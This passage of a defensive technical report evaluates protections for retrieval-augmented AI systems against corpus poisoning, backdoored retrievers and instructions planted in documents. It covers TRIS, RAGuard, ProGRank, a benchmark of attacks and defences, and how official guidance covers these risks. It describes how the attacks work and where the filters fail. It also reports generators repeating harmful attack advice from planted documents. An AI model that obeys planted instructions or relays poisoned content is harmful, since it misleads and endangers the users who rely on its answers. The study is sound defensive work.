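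A system can also check the retrieved documents with a second embedding model. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) groups the top 50 documents by their vectors in that model and keeps only the largest group. It also removes documents whose opening words closely match the question, as those in the PoisonedRAG attack do. Together, these filters cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO.

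Bin Munir and colleagues excluded poisoned training data from their study, so they didn't test this method against backdoors. It looks promising for that use because a second model from another source wouldn't share the hidden association. However, when they swapped the second model for others, they found that the method's success didn't come from the second model arranging vectors differently. Keeping the largest group could also backfire with a backdoored retriever. If the trigger moves the query next to the planted document, the retriever will also return that document's neighbours, and together they may form the largest group.

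When the attacker reworded the question inside the planted text, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on Natural Questions. Having a language model check each document reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per query.

*RAGuard* has a second layer that works on the answers. The generator answers once with all five documents and then five more times, leaving out a different document each time. The filter scores document i by

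A = (1 − s) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔH)

where s is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without document i, and ΔH is how much the generator's uncertainty falls when that document is missing. The filter removes the document with the highest score before the final answer. No attack succeeded on Natural Questions with this filter, in tests with 69 and 190 eligible queries. With so few queries, true success rates of up to about 4% and 2% would still be consistent with the results.

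The filter makes six generator calls per query, and it can remove a genuine document that contains the only correct answer. At 30% poisoning, it lowered the adversarially trained retriever's Recall@5 from 0.318 to 0.274. It can also miss two planted documents that make the same false claim, because removing either one barely changes the answer. The filter may more easily catch a backdoor that promotes one document, but it has no malicious document to remove when a backdoor hides the supporting evidence.

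Some defences depend on the retriever itself. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) reranks documents using gradient signals from the retriever, without retraining it, and reports better resistance to corpus poisoning. If the retriever has a backdoor, those signals come from a compromised model, so the version of ProGRank that uses a substitute model would be safer.

Zhang and colleagues benchmarked 13 corpus attacks and seven defences and found that methods for detecting poisoned text had a negligible effect on most attacks. Combining detection with changes to the prompt worked better but gave only partial protection. They also found retrieval by inner product easier to attack than retrieval by cosine similarity, because the inner product also depends on the vector's length.

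### Generators that ignore instructions in documents

Developers can train a generator to treat retrieved text as information, not commands, by giving it documents with planted instructions and rewarding answers that ignore those instructions. This would weaken attacks like Clop and Teglia's, in which the planted document contains an instruction to show a link or an advertisement. It wouldn't help when the document contains a false claim or vulnerable code, because the generator can repeat these without following any instruction.

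Thornton studied a related problem, whether generators repeat harmful advice from retrieved documents, by testing five of them on 15 scenarios each. Each scenario included five harmless documents alongside the planted pair. Thornton checked the answers automatically for usable attack instructions and separately used a language model to judge whether each was unsafe.

| Generator | Answers with usable attack instructions | Answers judged unsafe |
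|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 7 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Llama 4 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Llama 4 did worst on both measures. The other four are within two scenarios of each other on the first measure but far apart on the second, so their ranking depends on what counts as a failure. The test also gives little evidence about injected instructions, because the advice was written for the reader and didn't tell the generator to do anything. An operator should test separately whether its generator follows planted instructions, using ones that fit the subject of the question.

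### What official guidance covers

Four widely used documents recommend many of these controls, but mostly for AI models in general. NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines the attacks and discusses defences. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a top-ten list of risks for applications built on language models. *AI Data Security*, which the US agencies NSA and CISA published with partners in May 2025, explains how to protect data throughout an AI system's life. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and ways to counter them.

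| Guidance | Training data and weights | Documents in a RAG corpus | Retriever or embedding-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Data poisoning, model poisoning | Knowledge base poisoning | No separate category |
| OWASP list, 2025 | Data and model poisoning, supply chain | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Mentions poisoned "embedding data", with no separate entry for retrievers |
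| *AI Data Security* | Origin records, hashes and signatures for datasets | Covered by general advice on data used in operation | No separate treatment |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poisoned datasets, poisoned models | RAG poisoning | No separate technique |

OWASP comes closest to naming poisoned retriever fine-tuning as a risk. Its entry on data and model poisoning lists embedding data alongside pre-training and fine-tuning data. Its entry on vector and embedding weaknesses deals mainly with access to the stored vectors, recovery of private text from them, and malicious documents, and barely covers how the embedding model was trained.

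*AI Data Security* gives the most practical advice on datasets, and covers both attacks on web data that Carlini and colleagues described. OWASP and ATLAS both recommend bills of materials, and OWASP also recommends checking signatures and file hashes. All of this advice applies to retrievers, but a team that thinks of "the model" as the generator may never apply it to them. The team would avoid this by listing the retriever and any reranker as separate models in the organisation's inventory, each with its own training data and supplier.
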